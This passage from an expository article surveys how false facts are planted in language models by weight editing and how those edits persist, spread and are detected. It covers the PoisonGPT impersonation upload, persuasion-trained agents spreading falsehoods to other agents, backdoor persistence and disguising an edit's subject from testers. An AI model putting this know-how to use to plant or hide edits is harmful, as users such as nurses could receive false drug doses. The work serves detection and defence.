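Han and colleagues write that models fine-tuned from an altered base will inherit the false fact, but their persistence test does not cover this. They altered a model, asked it about the false fact, asked unrelated questions, and then repeated the first question in the same conversation. A conversation does not change the weights, so the model was almost certain to repeat the false fact.

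Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether inserted facts survive further training. They used ROME and other methods to insert 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL and compared these with 100 facts the model already knew. They then trained the edited models on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions. They removed training text that shared key words with the test questions, to avoid teaching the model the right answers.

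The inserted facts faded faster than the original knowledge. The model retained about 80% of the original facts after editing, and further training barely changed that share. One ROME edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple. The table shows the probability of three possible answers during training on web text. A dash means the answer was not among the top three.

| Stage | Apple (inserted) | Microsoft (true) | Intel |
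|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | – | 25.8% | – |
| After the edit | 99.2% | – | – |
| After 0.4 passes through the training text | 29.7% | – | 17.9% |
| After 0.8 passes | 12.6% | – | 18.3% |
| After 1.2 passes | 4.9% | – | 17.0% |
| After 2 passes | – | – | 24.7% |

The training removed the planted answer but did not restore the true one. Across Wen and Zhang's edits, the model usually switched to another answer of the same kind, such as a different company or country. A hospital that fine-tunes an altered model might therefore remove the 8,000 mg dose and end up with another wrong one. ROME's edits lasted better when the further training used short factual sentences like those in the edits.

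In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of editing and fine-tuning. They inserted between 100 and 10,000 facts at once with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the models on reasoning questions. For this training they used full fine-tuning, LoRA, which trains small added matrices and needs less computing power, and a variant of LoRA called DoRA. On one set of questions, edit success fell by an average of 16% of its previous value in GPT-J, 40% in Llama 2 and 41% in GPT-2 XL. The largest loss they highlight for AlphaEdit with LoRA was in Llama 2 with 1,000 facts, where success fell from 93.23% to 50.45%.

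Many edits fade, but many survive. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models keep edits better, but their own averages don't clearly support this, since Llama 2 has more weights than GPT-J and its edits faded more. Measured survival also depends on how success is scored. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered success by 30 points when the model had to produce the planted answer, but by less than 5 when it only had to rank that answer above the true one. A planted answer can stop being the model's top choice and still rank above the true one, as "Apple" still ranked above "Microsoft" partway through the training in Wen and Zhang's example.

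Edits tended to last longer when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", than when it was a rare one, such as the name of an order of lichens. In a few cases, a planted answer appeared only after further training. One edit was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think other edits had been suppressing the answer and the fine-tuning weakened those edits. A developer who tests a model only before fine-tuning it could miss such a fact.

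### Why training elsewhere can weaken an edit

The two studies seem to disagree about which layers can be trained without removing an edit. Wen and Zhang found that an edit in an early layer of GPT-2 XL lasted as well as original knowledge if they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers they had not edited still removed many edits. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, success fell from 100% to 60.3% when they trained only the unedited layers, to 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers, and to 90.55% when they trained all layers. The 90.55% figure is doubtful because their main results for the same model and method show a much larger loss from training all layers.

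The rank-one formula suggests an explanation for the rest. In the earlier worked example, the share of the edit's push that a key $q$ receives was

$$s(q) = 0.2\,q_1 + 0.8\,q_2$$

which is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key, $(1, 1)$. Suppose that further training changes the layers before the edited one, so that the same name now produces the key $(1, 0.5)$. The share falls to $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$. The edited matrix has not changed at all, but it now delivers only 60% of the push towards "Rome".

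Training only the layers after the edit leaves the key and the push unchanged. The later layers may respond to the push differently, but Wen and Zhang's result suggests that they often do not. Cheng and colleagues' unedited layers included some before the edited ones, and training those could shift the keys. Neither group tested this explanation, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' separate finding that fine-tuning moves a model's internal vectors further than editing does, and in an almost unrelated direction.

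Wen and Zhang suggest that original knowledge lasts because a model learns it from many different texts and stores it across many layers. If so, a claim taught through SDF should outlast one written by a direct edit. Slocum and colleagues did not test this by training their models further, and the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pre-training text largely faded during instruction training. Backdoors may last longer, since Youssef and colleagues report that those installed with BadEdit survive fine-tuning.

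### Quantization and merging

People who share open-weight models also compress them and combine them with other models. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how each process should affect an edit, but only a test on the actual model can show whether the false answer remains the most likely one.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so that the model needs less memory. Let the permitted values be a distance $d$ apart, and suppose that an edit raises a weight by a smaller amount $\delta$. Most such weights round to the same value as before, but a share $\delta/d$ of them round up to the next one. The average change is therefore

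$$\frac{\delta}{d} \times d = \delta$$

which is the same as without rounding. This assumes that the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values. An edit alters millions of weights, so many of the rounding errors should cancel out. Rounding coarse enough to destroy the edit would probably damage the model's other knowledge as well.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of models that share an ancestor. If an edited matrix $W + \Delta$ has weight $\alpha$ in the average and an unedited copy has the rest, the result is

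$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(W + \Delta) = W + \alpha\Delta$$

Averaging the weights of an edited model and a clean one equally halves the edit. In the worked example, the merged layer would return $(1.5, 0.5)$ for the tower's key, halfway between the old output $(1, 1)$ and the new one $(2, 0)$. Whether the merged model answers "Rome" depends on how far ahead the full edit had put that answer. Averaging in more clean models would weaken the edit further, but merging copies that all descend from the same edited model would leave it at full strength.

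### Passing the claim to other models

A false fact can also spread between models without anyone copying weights. Companies increasingly have several language models work together as agents that exchange messages, and one altered agent can tell the others that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment from *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Ju and colleagues first trained agents to be more persuasive, using examples of preferred and rejected answers. They then used ROME to insert false facts, some of them offensive, and had these agents talk with unaltered ones. The unaltered agents adopted the false claims increasingly often as the conversations went on.

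The persuasion training makes this a stronger attack than a rank-one edit alone. A plain edit makes a model state a claim, but Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that it gives the model little material for defending it. SDF might spread a claim more effectively, since their SDF models supplied supporting details and tried to persuade the model challenging them.

The unaltered agents repeat the claim because it is in the text they receive, as in prompt injection. Their weights don't change, so starting a new conversation should clear it. Ju and colleagues found that the claim lasted longer when agents stored their chat histories and looked them up in later conversations. Replacing the altered agent is then not enough, because the stored messages can still pass the claim to clean models.

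Han and colleagues warn that users of such systems will struggle to trace a wrong answer to its source, because the answer has passed through several steps. The agent that gives a nurse the false dose may be an unaltered model, so inspecting its weights would not reveal any tampering. An investigator would have to trace the messages back to the agent that first stated the dose, then ask that agent the same question with no history in its prompt.

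## Checking where a model came from and comparing it with the original

An attacker can get people to use an altered model by publishing it under a name they trust. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin did this in *PoisonGPT* with GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released on Hugging Face. A user who compared the altered model's files with the original's would have found the change immediately.

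### The PoisonGPT demonstration

Huynh and Hardouin, who worked at the company Mithril Security, used ROME to link the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" to Yuri Gagarin. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real publisher, EleutherAI. In their scenario, a school downloads the model to build a history tutor. The tutor gives the false answer when a student asks who first set foot on the moon, but answers another question correctly.

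Huynh and Hardouin also ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising hateful language, and the accuracy scores differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a platform that screened uploads with benchmarks would have accepted the edited model. That is probably right, but the test is weak. ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing or any other history, so it could not have detected either the false fact or damage to related facts. Their claim that the model stays accurate on every prompt except the target goes well beyond this evidence, and the heavy side effects that Mao and colleagues later measured for ROME make it unlikely.

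The false name was easier to defend against than the edit to the model's weights. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under the group's real name, so the impersonation relied on users overlooking a missing letter in the name. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin announced that the model was malicious. It is unknown how long the page would have stayed online without that announcement.

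Mithril Security was developing AICert, a tool for proving where a model came from, and used the article to invite readers to join the tool's waiting list. The company therefore had a commercial reason to make the threat look large, which is grounds for caution about its warning about "entire democracies". The technical claim does not depend on the company's word, because ROME's code is public and Han and colleagues later planted medical falsehoods in GPT-J with the same formula.

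PoisonGPT was a demonstration, not an attack on real users. The overview of malicious uses of editing by Youssef and colleagues lists research papers but no incidents. The lack of listed incidents is only weak evidence that nobody has carried out such an attack, because users would probably mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary error.

### Who is exposed

Most people never download a model but use ChatGPT, Claude or a similar service, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that edited models therefore endanger few people. They reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that specialists may be tempted to use an unfamiliar model advertised as better in their field.

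Youssef and colleagues rate how vulnerable different groups are. They rate companies that build or fine-tune models as low, because of their expertise, and people who run downloaded models as medium. They rate people who only read the output as high, since they may not know that a model wrote it. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on a survey or experiment.

The objection holds for an outsider who wants to edit ChatGPT's weights, but not for employees. Someone with write access to a company's stored weights could make the same rank-one edit, and every customer would then receive answers from the altered model. Customers could not compare it with the original because they have neither set of weights. The company could make the comparison if it had kept a trustworthy copy from the end of training. Closed models can also learn falsehoods from poisoned training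 text, which requires no access to the weights.

### Hashes and signatures

The cheapest check is to compare the downloaded file's hash with the publisher's. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found two different files that share one. If $F$ is the publisher's file, $F'$ the downloaded one and $H$ the hash function, then for practical purposes

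$$H(F') = H(F) \quad \text{means} \quad F' = F$$

Changing a single weight changes the model file's hash. The school in the PoisonGPT scenario would have seen a mismatch if it had gotten the correct hash from EleutherAI itself, since a page that offers an altered file can also display that file's hash.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, so under the standard described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The user's software verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends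 running these checks right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model.

A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the files since they were signed, but not that the right party signed them. The owner of the "EleuterAI" account could have signed the altered model, and the signature would have been valid for that account. CoSAI therefore has users decide which identities they trust before they verify anything.

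A signature also doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. CoSAI notes that an insider could tamper with a model after training and before publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, which would let the publisher compare the two versions. Even the earliest signature doesn't help if the model learned the false fact during training, because the original then contains it too and the hash still matches.

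A mismatch, for its part, is not proof of tampering. Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another file format also changes the hash.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantized copy, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights. Whoever quantized the model can sign the copy, but that signature does not show that the copy came from the signed original. A tester has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file to confirm where the copy came from.

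Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common file format for compressed models. They excluded two that contained no weight file. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything a tester needs. All of them omitted the build environment, including the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic, which can change how the software rounds the weights. The GGUF format has no field for these details.

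The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, not whether anyone could reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The information on the model pages was not enough to reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight recreated files were identical to the published ones on a common type of processor.

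Liu and Tsai rely on exact matches because a near match can hide tampering. They found that random changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless rounding differences, and that a targeted change could escape their statistical test altogether. But an exact match shows only that the weights weren't tampered with during compression. If the full-precision model already contained a false fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, a faithful compressed copy probably will too, and it will pass the check.

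### Subtracting the original weights

When the hashes differ, a tester who has both models can find out what changed. For each matrix, the tester subtracts the original $W$ from the suspect $W'$:

$$D = W' - W$$

Different kinds of change leave different patterns.

| What happened to the model | Matrices that differ | Form of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format without rounding | None | Zero |
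| One ROME edit | One | Rank one |
| A MEMIT edit with $N$ facts | One in each edited layer | Rank $N$ |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Usually many | Low rank in each |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all | Usually high rank |
| Full fine-tuning and a ROME edit | Potentially all | Usually high rank, with the edit mixed into one matrix |

In the worked example for ROME, the difference was

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

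The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so one row is enough to describe the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, every row of the difference would be a multiple of the same 6,400 numbers. Computers round weights when they save them, so the pattern is rarely exact. A tester would split $D$ into rank-one pieces and check whether one is far stronger than the rest. (The strengths of these pieces are the matrix's singular values.)

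A rank-one difference in a single MLP matrix is strong evidence that somebody used an editing method, because ordinary fine-tuning would not normally change one matrix in only one direction. It is not evidence of malice, since a developer who corrects an outdated fact with ROME leaves the same pattern. The tester still has to find out which fact the edit wrote into the model.

Fine-tuning can hide the pattern. If $F$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the edited matrix, the tester sees

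$$D = ab^\top + F$$

and cannot separate the two parts with certainty. The edit may still stand out if $F$ is small. The improved news summariser that Youssef and colleagues imagine could hide an edit in this way, but they did not measure how often a comparison of weights would still reveal one. Sun and colleagues, who provide the best evidence on reading edits from weight differences, worked with models that editing alone had changed.

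The comparison also depends on having the right original. Suppose a hospital downloads a tampered model from an untrustworthy source and fine-tunes it. Subtracting the downloaded weights from the fine-tuned ones will show only the hospital's own training, because the planted fact is in both. The tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with the developer's original release.

### Reading the edited fact from the difference

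Developers can edit a model to remove personal information, and Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether the resulting change in the weights reveals that information. Their method first identifies the subject of the edit and then the kind of statement that changed. They note that auditors can also use it to check whether an edit does what its publisher says.

For a ROME edit, the subject can be found by multiplying the difference by $C$, the matrix that summarises which keys ordinary text produces. ROME's formula contains $C^{-1}$, and the multiplication cancels it:

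$$DC = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top C}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k} = \frac{r\,k^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key $k$. In the worked example,

$$DC = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both rows point along $(1,1)$, the Eiffel Tower's key. The tester then runs a list of possible subjects through the original model, collects the key $q$ for each, and compares directions:

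$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{|k^\top q|}{\|k\|\,\|q\|}$$

The Eiffel Tower scores 1, while a subject with the key $(1,0)$ scores about 0.71. When an editor inserted many facts together, the difference contains a combination of their keys, and the tester looks for the subjects whose keys best fit that combination.

To find the statement, Sun and colleagues use the fact that an edited model becomes unusually certain of its answer. They put the subject into many sentence openings, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". For each opening they compute the entropy of the next token, a measure of uncertainty that is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. With $E$ for the entropy in the original model and $E'$ for the entropy in the edited one, the score is

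$$\frac{E - E'}{E' + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The opening with the highest score is the best guess. The tester can then give it to both models and compare their answers, here "Paris" and "Rome".

The method identified the subject of every ROME edit on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, although Sun and colleagues made only five such edits per model on each of two datasets. When MEMIT or AlphaEdit inserted 10 to 100 facts at once, the method found between 93% and 100% of the subjects on average. Recovering the exact sentence was harder. For MEMIT edits to short factual statements, the correct opening ranked first among 1,000 candidates in 35% to 57% of cases and in the top 20 in at least 94%. For edits written as questions, it ranked first in at most 40%. A tester would therefore have to read a short list of possible statements for each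 subject.

These results assume that the tester has the weights from before and after the edit and knows which editing method the attacker used. The matrix $C$ is easier to obtain, since about 100 samples of text gave nearly the same results for MEMIT as the usual 100,000. The lists of candidates must also contain the true subject and sentence. A hospital could list every drug it uses, but someone with no idea what the attacker cares about would need a much longer list. That longer list may be manageable, since the share of subjects Sun and colleagues found fell by at most 3% when they increased the number of candidates from 2,000 to 10 million.

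The search is less reliable when only the models' output probabilities are available. With 100 edits, comparing the probabilities before and after editing found between 43% and 96% of the edited subjects, depending mainly on the model.

Sun and colleagues also showed that an editor can disguise the subject of an edit. The difference between the original and edited weights still has low rank, so a tester could tell that somebody had edited the model but might identify the wrong subject. An edit may therefore be harmful even if the tester finds no suspicious name.

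### What platforms check in 2026

Model signing is in use, but adoption is uneven. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the OMS standard, has worked with Google's model platform Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This makes signing easier, but a model uploaded from an account whose name is a misspelling of a real publisher's would also get a valid signature.

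Hugging Face's checks concentrate on malware. Its *Malware Scanning* page says that the platform scans every file, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its scan results would appear there too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page explains that the scans are needed because some model formats can run hidden code on the user's computer. A ROME edit changes some of the model's weights but adds no code, so a malware scanner can't detect it, and a "safe" label on a file doesn't show whether the model's answers are true.

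Youssef and colleagues want platforms to verify that a published model came from the training its publisher describes. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. The badge would help users find honest publishers but would not expose an attacker, who has no reason to declare anything.

Verifying training is much harder than verifying a file. Huynh and Hardouin note that repeating a training run is often too expensive and, because of randomness in the hardware and software, does not give the same weights. Cryptographers are working on an alternative called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer show that a computation took place as described without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can certify that every training step used the declared data and weights. This would rule out a ROME edit added secretly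 after training, since the published weights would no longer match the certified ones, but it would not rule out false statements in the data.

These proofs are not ready for large models. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says work on them is beginning to produce prototypes. LoRA fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it leaves the original weights fixed. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training process takes too much computation at the scale of current language models. They instead prove how well a finished model predicts certain texts. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer produces the proof. For the operations they tested, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

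This test is quick enough to use, but it checks the model's behaviour, not its history. An auditor might notice that the model predicts the correct dose of acetaminophen badly, but only if one of the test texts includes that dose. Without such a text, the auditor would certify the altered model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Youssef and colleagues single out Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act as recognising the danger of targeted tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

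A model edited with ROME that a company downloads and fine-tunes fits that description well. An edit by the company's own employee fits less well because an employee is not obviously a third party. The article does not require hashes, signatures or weight comparisons. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is intended to cover technical and organisational solutions.

Recital 76, one of the Act's explanatory passages, makes clear that the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a European Commission report on the proposal for the law, adds that the requirement applies to a whole system, and that a model alone is not a system. Article 15 therefore applies to a company that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded model, but not to someone who only uploads altered weights. It may not cover a general chatbot that a nurse asks about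 a dose.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

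## Testing a model's answers when no original is at hand

A hospital may have downloaded a fine-tuned model of unknown history and have no original weights to compare it with. The hospital can still ask the model questions, but the usual tests for language models are almost useless for finding one false fact.

### Why general tests miss one false fact

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

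$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Han and colleagues found that their attack left perplexity unchanged and took this as a sign that such attacks are hard to detect.

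Editing one fact will almost always have little effect on perplexity, because perplexity is calculated from the average negative log probability of all the tokens in a test text. Suppose the text has 100,000 tokens and mentions the maximum dose of acetaminophen once. An edit lowers the probability of the correct figure from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The sum of the negative log probabilities grows by $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, but the average grows by only 0.00006, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.0006.

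Benchmarks have the same weakness. If one of 1,000 questions involves the edited fact, the edit can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. A model that gets 62% right would typically score about 1.5 points higher or lower on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. And without the original model, the tester doesn't know what the score should have been.

Mao and colleagues ran four general tests on Llama 3 8B before and after using ROME to insert misinformation, and averaged the results over five successive edits.

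| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.20 | 61.10 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 33.00 | 31.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60 | 99.60 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.20 | 83.90 |

The drops in score are about as large as the variation between runs. Inserting misinformation by fine-tuning raised the NaturalQuestions score to 38.00, so a tampered model can score higher than a clean one. The GSM8K score is surprisingly high for a model of this size. Lenient marking might explain it, and would also make the test less likely to detect damage.

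These small changes can be consistent with ROME's low locality score in the same study, where it changed most of the answers it should have left alone. A locality question tests a single fact, often one close to the edited subject, where overlapping keys cause the most disturbance. Arithmetic, which GSM8K tests, hardly depends on the key for any one name.

Benchmark scores also hide changes that cancel out. On BoolQ, every changed answer either introduces an error or corrects one. If an edit flipped 45 of 1,000 answers at random, it would spoil about 28 right answers and correct about 17 wrong ones, so the score would fall by only 1.1 points. A tester should therefore compare individual answers with a reliable reference.

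### Classifiers that look for edited facts

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that judges one fact at a time. Later papers call the method DEED, for detecting knowledge edits. The tester gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and passes two kinds of data to the classifier:

- the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the last transformer block
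- the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens

The classifier is AdaBoost, a standard method that combines the votes of many small decision trees. A tree that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples gets a vote of weight $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so a tree with a 10% error rate counts more than five times as much as one with a 40% error rate.

The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with four methods and kept only edits that worked on reworded prompts. They trained each classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited. The table shows the F1 scores for GPT-J on zsRE, a set of factual questions, and CounterFact, the collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues built.

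| Editing method | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% |
| No edit (control) | 48.0% | 46.2% |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because the edited model assigns an unusually high probability to the new answer. MEND also raises the probabilities the model assigns to its answers about unedited facts, and MALMEN changes the probabilities only slightly.

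The tester doesn't need to know of any edits in the suspect model. If it descends from a public base model, the tester can edit the base model, train the classifier on those edits and apply it to the suspect. A classifier trained this way on GPT-J detected ROME edits in a fine-tuned descendant with F1 scores of 91% to 93%. But the tester has to guess the editing method. For MALMEN, the facts used in training also matter. Classifiers trained on zsRE edits and tested on CounterFact edits scored only 25.9% for GPT-J and 6.8% for GPT-2 XL, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

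Even the good scores would mean many false alarms in practice, because half of the facts in the tests were edited. For ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the classifier caught 90.2% of edited facts, and 91.2% of the facts it flagged were edited. It must therefore have wrongly flagged

$$0.902\left(\frac{1}{0.912} - 1\right) \approx 0.087$$

of the unedited facts. A hospital that checked 1,000 drug facts, one of them edited, would probably catch the edit along with about 87 false alarms.

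The classifier may also respond to certainty in general. GPT-J correctly answered only about a quarter of zsRE's questions before editing, so it was probably unsure about many of the unedited facts in the test. A model is also very certain of facts it knows well, such as the capital of France, and the classifier might flag more of those as edited. In a related test, the researchers paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". The F1 score for MEMIT edits on zsRE fell from 88.7% to 71.3%.

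A hospital that checks every answer against a drug reference will find a false dose without a classifier. DEED is more useful after that, for judging whether the model learned the error in ordinary training or somebody edited it in.

### Naming the type of edit

DEED would flag both honest corrections and planted falsehoods. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell them apart, a task they call KETI. Their categories were factual updates, misinformation, bias, offensive text, harmful advice and unedited answers. Across four models and three editing methods, the average F1 score was 0.745, and even the best classifier had an error rate of 13.82%.

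These classifiers may not always have been detecting edits. The editing method UnKE almost completely failed on Llama 2 13B, which gave the planted answer to 2.1% of questions after editing and 1.2% before, yet one classifier still scored 0.819. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces too. However, the classifier's input also reflected the question, and a question about cheating on taxes suggests a category whether or not anyone has edited the answer. The hardest category to recognise was "unedited", which is difficult to infer from a question's topic.

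Classifiers performed unevenly on editing methods they had not been trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B edited with GRACE, a classifier trained on GRACE edits scored 0.834, but the same type of classifier trained on edits made by fine-tuning one layer scored 0.342. Scores dropped little in some other combinations. Mao and colleagues also found that their similar detector needed training for each editing method and did not work well on new ones.

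The classifiers did worst on unedited models. Li and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.005 and 0.331, but these exaggerate the failure because they average over several categories when only "unedited" can be correct. Reversing the averaging shows that the classifiers recognised fewer than 30% of unedited answers in 20 of 24 combinations of model, classifier and training method, though in another they recognised almost 99%. A hospital that tested an unedited model would usually conclude, wrongly, that somebody had edited most of the model's answers. One likely reason is that every "unedited" example in the training data came from a model with more than a thousand edits elsewhere.

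Some of these methods also work without access to a model's weights. DEED lost little accuracy in most cases when it used only the ten most likely tokens, and one version of KETI uses only the question, the answer and the token probabilities. Providers differ in how many token probabilities they give customers. When Li and colleagues compared them, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 and Claude returned none.

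### Detection without training, and the need for a suspect

The test in *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) uses only the released model and removes the need for a base model, a trained classifier or a guess about the editing method. It looks for signs of an earlier answer that remain after an edit. Across five models and six methods of editing or removing knowledge, its average F1 score was 84.2%, about a quarter higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

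One study excluded knowledge changed by fine-tuning, and the DEED study left it for future work. Li and colleagues included a form of fine-tuning, but it trained one layer on short answers. None of the three studies tested a claim taught through thousands of varied documents, as in SDF, so a clean result from their detectors does not rule out such a claim. Slocum and colleagues did use truth probes on SDF claims, but the probes missed some of the most plausible ones.

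All of these detectors also depend on the tester asking about the altered fact. If the tester asks about aspirin and the attacker has changed acetaminophen, even a perfect classifier will find nothing. Youssef and colleagues list this among the reasons that detection has limited practical benefit. Repair methods can have the same problem. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tester has already identified the facts to restore.

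### Asking about the same fact in several ways

A tester can also look for contradictions in the model's answers without special software. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT suppress a model's old knowledge rather than overwriting it, and argue that this is why related facts fail to change. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that an edited model can return to its original answer in certain contexts.

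A tester could ask the model for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen and then, in a new conversation, ask how many 500 mg tablets an adult may take in a day. Answers of "8,000 mg" and "eight tablets" would contradict each other, because eight tablets contain 4,000 mg. The tester could also describe a patient who has taken 6,000 mg and ask whether that is safe.

A contradiction is a good reason to check the fact, but it is weak evidence of tampering because unedited models contradict themselves too. Consistent answers don't rule out tampering either, since a model trained with SDF may give the false dose every time and argue that sixteen tablets are safe.

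### Checking answers against outside sources

A hospital can also check answers during everyday use. If every answer is checked, this covers questions that nobody thought to test beforehand. Han and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: have a second language model judge the answers, compare them with a medical knowledge base such as PubMed, or use retrieval to base them on current evidence.

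A curated drug reference is the best check for a dose, because it contains a specific number to compare with the model's answer. The check fails when the reference has no entry for the claim or when the correct figure depends on the patient, for example on age or liver disease. Software also has to extract the claim correctly from the model's prose. Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen flagged many harmless passages, and the relations they list do not include doses.

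Retrieval is less dependable. Han and colleagues warn that different wordings of a query can retrieve different documents, and that outdated or biased documents can mislead the model. The altered model still writes the answer and may direct a user to the wrong information. Busy staff may not notice a small difference between the answer and the guideline it cites.

Because a reliable document can also mask a false dose in the weights, a tester should ask each question without retrieval as well.

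A second model helps most when it comes from a different developer. Suppose that each model gets 5% of drug questions wrong and that their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 questions, exactly one of them will be wrong about

$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 95$$

times, so a pharmacist would have to look up roughly 95 disagreements instead of 1,000 answers. The planted dose would very likely be among them. In reality, models learn from much of the same web text and share some errors, including any that an attacker has planted there. If both models descend from the same altered base, they may agree on the false dose, and the comparison will miss it.

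### Choosing which facts to test

A hospital cannot test everything a model might say, but it can identify the facts its patients depend on, and could start with its own drug list. Five facts about each of 800 drugs, such as the maximum dose, main use, main contraindication, use in children and use in pregnancy, make 4,000 facts. Wording each one three ways gives 12,000 questions, which one computer could run in about 17 hours at five seconds per answer.

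Interactions between drugs are harder to cover. Eight hundred drugs form 319,600 pairs, so the hospital has to set priorities. A rough rule is to rank each fact by

$$\text{priority} = \text{how often staff ask} \times \text{harm if wrong} \times \text{chance that nobody notices}$$

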